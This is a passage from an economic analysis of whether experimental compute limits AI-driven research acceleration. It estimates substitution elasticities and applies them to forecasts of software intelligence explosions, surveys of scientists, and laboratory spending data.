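Suppose the survey answers are taken at face value, the best researchers differ from ordinary ones only in doing more of the same work, and compute has half the weight today. Each of the best researchers would then have to do the work of about 56 median colleagues to produce a 6.25-fold difference at a σ of 0.7. At a σ of one the figure is 39, so the survey hardly helps to choose between values of σ. Both figures seem high for people who passed the same hiring process. More plausibly, the best researchers also get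 more out of each experiment, as the separate answer about selection suggests.

### Do stronger models need fewer experiments?

A laboratory can test this directly by giving the same problem to a weaker and a stronger AI model and counting the experiments each runs. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has built something close to such a test. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike Earth's. A system called Albert, which runs on whichever model ARIA chooses, has up to 24 hours to find the laws with simulated instruments. Because the laws are invented, Albert can't simply recall them.

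Scores rose considerably but unevenly as new models came out over about six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Neither found more than three laws in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. ARIA reports scores and running times for these worlds but not the number of experiments, so the newer models may have found more laws by running more experiments. The scoring also doesn't penalize wrong laws, so a model can raise its score by guessing.

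In a second task, Albert mixes 40 compounds to make the best material it can. Letting it write its own programs or keep notes on good strategies helped surprisingly little. The score combines the material's quality with a penalty for each experiment, so to show whether stronger models need less data, ARIA would have to report how many experiments each model took to reach the same quality.

*TasteVal* makes that comparison for AI research, and the best model needed less chip time than the best human experts. The result doesn't show whether the model thought better or just thought more. One way to find out would be to give a weaker model ten or a hundred times as long to think between experiments. If it caught up, the stronger model's advantage would count as extra labour and would not raise the ceiling.

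Other researchers are trying to improve selection. An AI research agent can propose far more experiments than it can run, since a single one may take days of chip time. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Weston, Foerster and colleagues (2026) train models to rank the proposals in advance, so that a fixed budget goes to the most promising. Ranking can raise the success rate, but it can't produce a better idea than the best one proposed.

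Models seem much weaker at judging whole research projects. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had rated. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 percent of pairs, while another human expert would agree on an estimated 77 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs, the model's score could be luck. Projects like these give slower and less clear feedback than the problems in *TasteVal*, and this may be why models have learned so little about them. But the experts' ratings are also opinions, and a model that disagrees with them could be right. Finding out would require carrying out both projects in each pair, which would take many experiments.

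## How much does the assumption change forecasts of AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Many forecasters expect it to be fast, because better AI can do more AI research, which produces still better AI. If this loop keeps accelerating without added hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion. Fixed hardware limits the compute available for experiments, so forecasts of such an explosion depend heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments.

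### When can software improve itself explosively?

Besides estimating σ from companies' spending, Whitfill and Wu worked out the conditions for an explosion. Suppose a company has an AI that can do everything its researchers do, and each copy takes c units of compute to run. If the company sets aside K units for this, it can run AK/c copies, because better algorithms (A) let the same chips do more. With H human researchers as well, algorithms improve at the rate

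Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(E, H + AK/c)^λ

Because E, H and K are fixed, the growth of A depends on the total power of A on the right-hand side when A is large. If that power is above one, every improvement raises the percentage growth rate, and A would reach infinity at a finite date. If it is below one, the percentage growth rate falls. The total power depends on how F changes as the number of AI researchers grows.

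| σ | Research effort, F | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Approaches the ceiling, α^(1/ρ) · E | φ > 1 |
| One | Grows as A^(1−α) | φ + (1−α)λ > 1 |
| Above one | Grows in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below one, extra AI researchers eventually stop helping, and only φ can sustain the acceleration. But if φ were above one, progress would also explode for a team of ten people who never hired anyone or bought another chip. Whitfill and Wu find this "fairly implausible", and Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of past software progress also put φ below one.

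The other two conditions are much easier to meet. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses median values that correspond to a φ of 0.75, a λ of 0.6 and equal weights on thinking and compute. The total power of A is then 0.75 if σ is below one, 1.05 if σ is one, and 1.35 if σ is above one. An explosion is therefore impossible, just possible or easy depending only on σ, given the same evidence about how fast ideas get harder to find.

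### Before the limit

These conditions describe what happens as A goes to infinity, which can make a tiny difference in σ look decisive. If σ is 0.99, they rule out an explosion, but with equal weights the speed ceiling is about 6 × 10²⁹ times today's pace, which is too high to matter in practice. Davidson and Houlden guess that algorithms will reach their physical limits after improving by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so a forecast depends on what happens over that range.

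The table shows the speed of research with equal weights and fixed experimental compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The last two rows show the ends of Forethought's preferred range. Based on this range, Forethought concludes that compute probably won't block a software intelligence explosion in its early stages, but could well block it after a few orders of magnitude of progress.

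This is reasonable as a claim about speed, but an explosion also requires the speed to keep rising. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises with one percent more thinking. Once AI does nearly all the thinking, progress accelerates only while

λ · s > 1 − φ

With Davidson and Houlden's median values, s has to stay above 0.42 to keep research from slowing down as ideas get harder to find. s starts at 0.5 and stays there if σ is 1. If σ is 0.83, s falls below 0.42 by the time thinking has grown 5.4-fold, and if σ is 0.71, by the time it has grown 2.3-fold. Research then slows down, though it may still be several times as fast as today.

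This might explain Epoch AI's claim that with σ at the manufacturing value of 0.7, a software explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude" of improvement. Forethought could not tell where that limit came from and tried to reconstruct the argument from the speed ceiling. The point where acceleration ends fits the claim better, since it comes after a 2.3-fold increase, well under an order of magnitude.

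The result also depends on the returns to research, which Davidson and Houlden summarise as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Their median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If r is 3.6 and λ is unchanged, acceleration lasts until thinking has grown about 100-fold with a σ of 0.71, or about 9,000-fold with a σ of 0.83. If r is 0.4, acceleration never starts, even with a σ of one. Epoch AI also conceded that it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

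### When better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

Some critics think the CES function is the wrong tool for research with constant compute. It describes how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how today's discoveries affect tomorrow's research. They propose to model that feedback directly, with a formula in which better algorithms make both the chips and the researchers more productive:

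Ȧ = θ · A^φ · (A^δ · E)^a · (A^η · L)^b

Here δ is the percentage by which one percent better algorithms increase the experiments that the same chips can run, and η is the same for thinking. The exponents a and b describe how much more experiments and more thinking speed up discovery. With E and L fixed, there is an explosion if

φ + aδ + bη > 1

The critics are right that an estimate of σ can't settle the matter without δ and η. However, multiplying powers of the two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas function again, so this formula assumes that σ is one. We can avoid that by putting the same two effects inside a CES function. If σ is below one, research effort eventually grows at the pace of the slower input, and the condition becomes

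φ + λ · min(δ, η) > 1

If δ is zero, this is Whitfill and Wu's condition for complements. But if better algorithms multiply experiments as fast as they multiply thinking, so that both δ and η are one, the condition is φ + λ > 1 for every value of σ. An explosion is then possible even if each experiment always needs a fixed amount of thought.

Davidson and Houlden's figures give a rough estimate of δ. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. Training efficiency doubles only about every six months. Each doubling of software therefore lets a company run about 1.4 times as many experiments at a fixed level of capability, which makes δ one half. With their other median values, the total power of A is 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.05, just enough for an explosion.

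If researchers need experiments near frontier scale, though, δ is zero, because better algorithms don't increase the number of these they can run. So when σ is below one, the dispute over how large experiments have to be matters more than the exact value of σ.

### What the main forecasts assume

Davidson and Houlden simulate AI progress after a company becomes able to replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much thinking. They hold compute fixed and set σ to one, which they call an important assumption. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, counting both hardware and software, and they attribute half of that progress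 to software.

We can see how much σ matters by putting a CES function into their model and keeping their other median values. In this version, the penalty for duplicated work applies to all the extra thinking.

| σ | Initial speed-up of software progress | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.83 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

With no AI researchers and no new chips, the last column would be 0.5. Lowering σ from one to 0.83 therefore removes most of the explosion, even though Forethought considers both values plausible. Some of the loss comes from the smaller initial speed-up. If we set the initial speed-up to eight, Davidson and Houlden's median, a σ of 0.83 gives 1.6 years of progress. These figures are rough because Davidson and Houlden chose the other values with a σ of one in mind, and a proper re-estimate could change them.

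The median speed-up of eight is lower than most of the estimates collected. Five AI researchers considered the same scenario, and their direct answers imply a tenfold speed-up in software progress, while their answers about each source of improvement separately imply a 28-fold one. Another group of researchers gave an estimate of 21-fold and said that with a tenth of the compute they would progress about 40 percent more slowly. If they are right about the effect of less compute, compute has a weight of only about 0.15 at a σ of 0.71, and the speed ceiling is about 115 instead of 5.7. Their answer is hard to reconcile with the Gemini researcher's guess that ten times the compute would make progress five times as fast.

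In a separate estimate for Forethought a few months earlier, which allowed for compute bottlenecks, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defined one as an increase in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, and has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this means at least five years of progress in under one. In the simulations, the chance of that much progress must be between 20 and 60 percent. Davidson's allowance for bottlenecks thus lowers the odds somewhat, but far from decisively.

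A model with σ below one doesn't always forecast a slow takeoff. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, an early attempt to calculate takeoff speeds, treats tasks as complements, but it also includes better hardware and growing investment in chips, so the scarce input doesn't stay scarce. *GATE*, Epoch AI's later model of automation, sets σ between tasks at 0.61, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models of this kind use values from 0.5 to 0.67. These values describe how tasks combine, so they aren't directly comparable with a σ between thinking and experimental compute.

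The AI Futures Project's forecast, which Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote to accompany the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts a faster takeoff and doesn't use σ. They listed specific ways to get more from the same chips, such as running smaller experiments and wasting less compute, and estimated the gain from each. In total, they estimated a fivefold speed-up from AI that codes better than anyone, and a 417-fold speed-up from AI that is better than the best human researchers. Davidson and Houlden read the forecast as roughly six years of AI progress in eight months, and think there is about a 20 percent chance that progress will be faster than that.

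With equal weights, a 417-fold speed-up requires a σ of at least 0.9 if greater intelligence only acts as extra labour. A lower σ could be enough if better judgement makes each experiment far more valuable. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that it will, so someone who rejects their forecast should probably dispute their view of research judgement before disputing σ.

For science as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. Effort would first have to jump about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast, because some work is duplicated, and then grow 40 percent a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. In the paper's conservative scenario, thinking grows ten-million-fold. In a Cobb-Douglas function with the paper's weight of 0.7 on thinking, that raises research effort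 almost 80,000-fold, far more than the 600-fold required.

If σ is 0.71 and laboratories stay as they are, the same increase in thinking raises research effort only about 20-fold, and the forecast fails. Without more laboratories, it holds only if σ is at least 0.86. But a 20-fold increase is close to the initial jump of 21.5, so after that, laboratories could supply the necessary growth by expanding about 40 percent a year. That is much faster than research equipment normally grows, though slower than the recent growth in AI chips. The forecast for science therefore depends at least as much on how fast people and robots can build laboratories as on σ.

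### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues tried in September 2026 to work out whether AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities that companies could in principle measure:

(g_A / g_R) · ε(R, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

g_A and g_R are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. ε(R, C) is how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and ε(C, A) is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first term is one. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

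Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive. The actual gain per point seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points.

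The 9 percent comes from staff's estimates of their own productivity, not from a measurement of research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The 9 percent also describes only people's work, while research needs compute too. If thinking has half the weight, quadrupling it raises research effort by 4.4 percent per point when σ is one and 3.8 percent when σ is 0.71. The value of σ makes little difference here because thinking has only quadrupled.

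The 15 percent threshold is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms for the whole process of building a model improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent implied by the staff survey but still above 4.4 percent. The 9 percent is also an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be about 19 percent per point.

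σ becomes important as AI does more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating ε(R, C) by multiplying two numbers: the extra AI researchers that one more point of capability is worth, and the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older data suggest that a point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. So to reach the 15 percent threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of research spending. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share, but it is probably low. If σ is above one, the share can keep rising as AI thinking gets cheaper, while if σ is below one, it eventually shrinks.

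### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work a given amount of compute can do. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly, because if AI is efficient but can't do some tasks, it has to wait for people to do them, and if it can do every task but inefficiently, it provides too little labour.

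In the notation used here, the conditions are

λη / (1−φ) > 1 and λμ / [(1−σ)(1−φ)] > 1

where one percent better technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. To estimate the capability side, the paper uses METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. These have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By its estimate, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work.

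The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition is only narrowly met. When the paper draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion follows in 49 percent of cases, but it cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the variation in the outcome, while σ accounts for only 2 percent.

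σ matters so little mainly because capability has room to spare. At a σ of zero, the capability figure falls from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still above one.

But the model leaves out experimental compute, as the paper acknowledges. If we added near-frontier experiments as a task whose share never shrinks, research effort would again have a ceiling whenever σ was below one. The 2 percent figure is therefore no reason to worry less about a shortage of chips for experiments.

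### What the acceleration at Anthropic can tell us

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, provides direct evidence of acceleration. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

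This estimate is better evidence than staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. People also find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. An estimate based on how quickly the models improved avoids most of these problems.

The doubling is only weak evidence about σ. Suppose thinking and compute have equal weights and AI's help explains the whole speed-up. Anthropic would need four times as much effective thinking as without AI if σ is one, and 5.2 times as much if σ is 0.71. Both are plausible, and the fourfold gain that staff reported fits either about equally well. If σ were one half, even unlimited thinking would at most double the pace, so the assessment is evidence against strong complementarity combined with a large weight on compute. A σ of one half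 would still be possible if the weight on compute were 0.3.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself, since a company with σ well below one would see an early speed-up too. Well-specified tasks may also be a favourable case. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and warn that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. Outsiders can't check much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might speed up other developers.

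### Which conclusions survive

The table shows the results of the calculations above for three values of σ. Thinking has a weight of 0.5, except in the two rows about science as a whole, where it has a weight of 0.7. "Fixed-capability experiments" need less compute as algorithms improve, while near-frontier ones do not.

| Conclusion | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the thinking at least doubles the pace of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
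| A thousand times the thinking makes research at least ten times as fast | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software alone can explode if research needs near-frontier experiments | No | No | Just |
| Software alone can explode if fixed-capability experiments are enough | Just | Just | Yes |
| Full automation brings three years of AI progress in one, with no new chips | No | No | Just |
| Science makes a century of progress in a decade with today's laboratories | No | No | Yes |
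| Science makes a century of progress in a decade if laboratories grow 40 percent a year | Just | Yes | Yes |
| The productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported are below the 15 percent threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

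## What would we see if experiments were becoming the bottleneck?

As AI makes thinking more plentiful, the share of laboratories' money spent on experiments should grow if thinking and experiments are complements, and shrink if they are substitutes. This prediction applies to tenfold changes as well as thousandfold ones, so we could check it fairly soon.

When a laboratory minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from one percent more of it. In the CES function, that gain is α(E/Y)^ρ for experiments and (1−α)(L/Y)^ρ for thinking. Dividing the first by the second gives

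spending on experiments / spending on thinking = (α/(1−α)) · (E/L)^ρ

If thinking grows faster than experiments, E/L falls. The right-hand side then rises if σ is below one, because ρ is negative, stays the same if σ is exactly one, and falls if σ is above one.

Suppose a laboratory spends 30 percent of its budget on experiments and 70 percent on thinking, and then gets ten times as much thinking with the same experimental inputs. If σ is 0.7, ρ is −3/7, and the ratio of spending on experiments to spending on thinking is multiplied by (1/10)^(−3/7), or about 2.7. The ratio rises from 0.43 to 1.15, so the share spent on experiments rises from 30 percent to about 53 percent. The table gives the share for other cases.

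| σ | Twice the thinking | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 81% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 53% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 36% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 17% | 8% |

A laboratory can use ten times as much thinking and still spend a smaller share of its money on it. If σ is 0.7, the laboratory only wants that much thinking once the price of thinking has fallen about 27-fold relative to the price of experiments, so the share falls. If σ is 1.5, a fall of less than fivefold is enough, and the share rises.

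### Queues, prices and untested ideas

Many laboratories can't get more experiments by paying more. If a university charges a fixed fee for its electron microscope, a shortage of microscope time lengthens the waiting list instead of raising the fee. Where prices can change, a shortage should raise the prices of instruments and the pay of technicians.

These signs depend on σ much as the cost share does. If thinking becomes ten times cheaper while the laboratory's budget and the price of bench time stay the same, the laboratory's demand for bench time rises 54 percent with σ at 0.7, stays the same with σ at one, and falls 60 percent with σ at 1.5. So as long as budgets stay the same, longer queues are good evidence that σ is below one. But if funders respond to better AI by tripling research budgets, queues could lengthen at any of these values.

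Technicians' pay may be easier to interpret than instrument prices, which also change with tariffs and the cost of parts. Comparing technicians' pay with that of data analysts at the same institutions would remove the effect of general wage inflation. If AI does much of the analysts' work while experiments become scarce, technicians' pay should rise relative to analysts' pay.

A growing stock of untested hypotheses is weaker evidence of a bottleneck, because untested ideas pile up at almost any σ once ideas become easier to produce than to test. A laboratory that used to have 40 ideas and test 20 might now have 1,000 and still test 20. Its backlog has grown from 20 to 980, but it may be discovering much more than before, because it can pick the best 20 of 1,000. To tell whether thinking is making up for scarce experiments, we would need to know whether each test now yields more.

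### What scientists say has changed

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the most detailed evidence on the backlog. It used three sources. The first was a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Software removed personal and educational use, kept the occupations that do most research, and then picked out the scientific work. The second was an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures, and how often scientists cite them. The third was a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

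The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. It is less clear how much time they save overall, because they also have to check the AI's work. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that among those who save time, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, someone who spends a quarter of that time on it saves a little over five hours.

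Forty-one percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 43.5 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. However, only about a quarter named experiments or data collection as their constraint, though the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Many of those whose bottleneck had moved were presumably held up by another later stage, such as checking results.

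Checking a result can require thinking or experiment, depending on the field. A mathematician can check a proof by thinking or have a computer do it, but a biologist checking a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it. Survey respondents in the health and life sciences reported spending the highest share of their saved time on validation. We would expect this if AI is producing predictions faster than people can test them, but the survey doesn't separate time spent reading from time spent in the lab.

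Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though they were probably plausible enough to be worth considering. Their quality is what we most need to know, because the backlog does little harm if most of them are slightly worse versions of ideas the laboratory is already testing. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which suggests that at least some of the extra ideas are minor.

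The study also calls general-purpose language models and specialised models complements, because scientists use them for different tasks. This uses "complements" in its everyday sense and compares two kinds of AI, so it isn't evidence about whether σ between thinking and experiments is below one.

The survey's sample may overrepresent frequent AI users, as Hall points out, because Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels. People's memories of what limited their work two years ago are also not very reliable. Still, Google had no obvious interest in finding that laboratory work limits AI's benefits. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, similarly describes how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

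### A second survey points partly the other way

In November, OpenAI published its own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026). It analysed about 580,000 scientific messages from 1,819 academics who had joined a programme that gives researchers access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Requests for AI to carry out research from start to finish made up only 0.4 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

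The study also surveyed 251 of the participants, who estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) gives the range across eight research activities, from 1.35 times for managing research to 2.83 times for writing code. The difficulty respondents mentioned most often, at 45 percent, was checking and correcting the AI's output.

When Liao and colleagues asked scientists to choose up to three limits on their work, 52 percent chose time or staffing, 44 percent chose funding, and 26 percent chose difficulty validating or reproducing results. Many scientists with good access to AI therefore still feel short of time or staff. This doesn't contradict the Google survey, which also covered how the bottleneck had moved, but it gives reason to doubt that experiments have already become the main limit for most scientists. The answers are hard to divide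 between thinking and experiment, since "staffing" includes technicians and funding pays for both.

Expectations differed between fields roughly as we would expect if experiments were in short supply. The survey asked people to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. In mathematics and statistics, 31 percent expected AI to cut this to three years or less, compared with 28 percent in computing and 10 percent in engineering. But these are guesses from people who had applied for more AI, and each field had few respondents.

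*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported productivity gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. The gap between the two surveys gives his doubt some support. For someone who works 40 hours a week, doing the same work without AI would take 47 hours by the Google figure and 76 by the OpenAI one. The OpenAI participants may have been thinking only of tasks where they use AI, or they may really benefit much more.

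The difference between the Google and OpenAI figures affects how soon we could learn anything from the cost share. If all of the work is thinking and experiments start at 30 percent of costs, the Google figure implies a current share of 31.5 percent if σ is 0.7 and 28.9 percent if σ is 1.5. No research statistics are accurate enough to detect a difference that small. The OpenAI figure implies shares of 36 and 26 percent, which we might be able to tell apart with careful accounts.

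### What the spending records show so far

We can't yet run the test with American research statistics. Labour makes up around 70 percent of research spending, but the new official accounts that separate research pay from other costs end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT was released.

Newer figures would still be easy to misread, because the accounts separate pay from all other spending, not thinking from experiments. Suppose a laboratory once spent $70 of every $100 on pay and $30 on experiments, and now spends $50 on pay, $25 on AI services and $25 on experiments. The share spent on experiments has fallen from 30 to 25 percent, but the non-labour share has risen from 30 to 50 percent, which could be mistaken for a growing shortage of experiments.

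AI companies have the same problem, since the chips that run experiments can also run AI researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a July announcement of a new model, reports that the share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding rose 100-fold over six months. Over the same period, the company's internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process), grew about 22-fold. OpenAI added that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

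A 100-fold increase in a share means it started at 1 percent or less. If it went from 0.01 to 1 percent, experiments lost almost no computing. If it went from 0.5 to 50 percent, the company moved about half of its research computing from experiments to thinking. OpenAI did not say which is closer. Even a large shift wouldn't establish that σ is above one, because AI may have taken over work that staff used to do. The comparison to watch is between combined spending on staff and AI researchers and spending on experiments.

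OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives more detail about the thinking. Before June, its AI agents worked fewer hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. But an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

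The number of experiments grew too. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. But the company's computing power also grew, so the increase may not mean that extra thinking was getting more experiments out of the same equipment. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. About half of the computing that year went to research and development, a smaller share than in 2024, so the amount for research probably at least doubled. With both inputs growing this quickly, E/L may have changed little, in which case the cost share would stay roughly the same whatever σ is.

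Two other observations come closer to showing where the shortages are. First, posts have fallen in one of the main internal channels where OpenAI's researchers ask each other for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions because few people came. The queue for one kind of thinking, help from colleagues, has therefore become shorter. Second, there was no sign of spare chips when new security rules restricted work on a model called Astra in August. The computing power allocated to Astra-class training fell 59 percent in a week, and training on other models took up about 85 percent of what this freed.

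That speed suggests researchers had plenty of experiments waiting for chips. But a company that pays for its chips should want to keep them busy whatever σ is, so we would also need to know how valuable the substitute experiments were. Chips were scarce if the substitutes were nearly as good as the experiments they replaced, but worth little at the margin if researchers were just filling idle machines. OpenAI describes computing power as a limit that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

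### How the share can mislead

Cheaper equipment can hide a shortage of experiments. If laboratories double their experiments while thinking grows tenfold, experiments' share of research spending rises from 30 to 46 percent at a σ of 0.7, compared with 53 percent if the number of experiments stays the same. When the inputs are complements, the share falls if experiments grow faster than thinking. This is plausible, since Ekerdt found that non-labour inputs have long grown much faster than the research workforce. We therefore need to know quantities or prices as well as spending. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index fits, because computing prices fall quickly while wages do not. They suggest that companies publish their total research spending and their own price index.

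What counts as one experiment also matters. As in Whitfill and Wu's data, the same rise in the share can mean that σ is above one if any computation is useful, or below one if research needs near-frontier experiments.

Very cheap AI causes a different error, because a laboratory's spending on AI is a poor guide to how much thinking it gets. Some of that thinking is free. OpenAI, for example, plans to extend its programme for academics to as many as 200,000 researchers. Suppose the share of a laboratory's spending that goes to experiments rises from 30 to 35 percent. If its thinking has doubled, σ is about 0.75 and the speed ceiling is around 39 times the original pace. If its thinking has grown tenfold, σ is 0.91 and the ceiling is about 190,000 times the original pace. AI companies' usage records could help measure how much thinking laboratories get. Besides the Google and OpenAI samples,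 Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. But researchers would still have to convert a count of sessions into an amount of useful thinking.

Finally, many laboratories don't choose how to divide their budgets. If a grant reserves 30 percent for equipment and supplies, that share will stay at 30 percent however abundant thinking becomes, and an economist might wrongly conclude that σ is one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when a company divides its money imperfectly, its spending reflects what it believes each input is worth, but a grant's categories may reflect only what a funder believed several years ago. In that case, waiting lists and requests to move money between categories are better evidence than budgets.

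### Which figures would tell us most

The most useful single data series would be an AI company's quarterly spending on staff, on running AI researchers, and on experiments. Thinking is growing faster at AI companies than in most laboratories, chips have a market price, and no funder fixes the budget. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research. The company would also have to publish how much work its AI does and how many experiments of each size the company runs.

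For laboratory science, the best source is probably the booking records of shared facilities such as microscopy and sequencing centres. They contain hours, fees and waiting times, often for hundreds of research groups. Combined with data on each group's budget and AI use, they would show whether groups that adopted AI early began requesting more instrument time than similar groups that adopted it late. Both kinds of group face the same instrument prices, so falling prices would not distort the comparison much. Automated laboratories could complicate it by adding capacity outside these centres, but James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that, for now, they are expensive and mostly limited to some chemistry experiments.

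New data from AI companies might also let us avoid the dispute over what counts as an experiment. In the past, companies' computing power per worker rose while the number of near-frontier experiments per worker probably did not, so the two measures gave opposite answers. If AI thinking starts to grow faster than computing power, experimental inputs per unit of thinking will fall by either measure. A rising share of spending on experiments would then imply that σ is below one, and a falling share that it is above one, however large useful experiments have to be.
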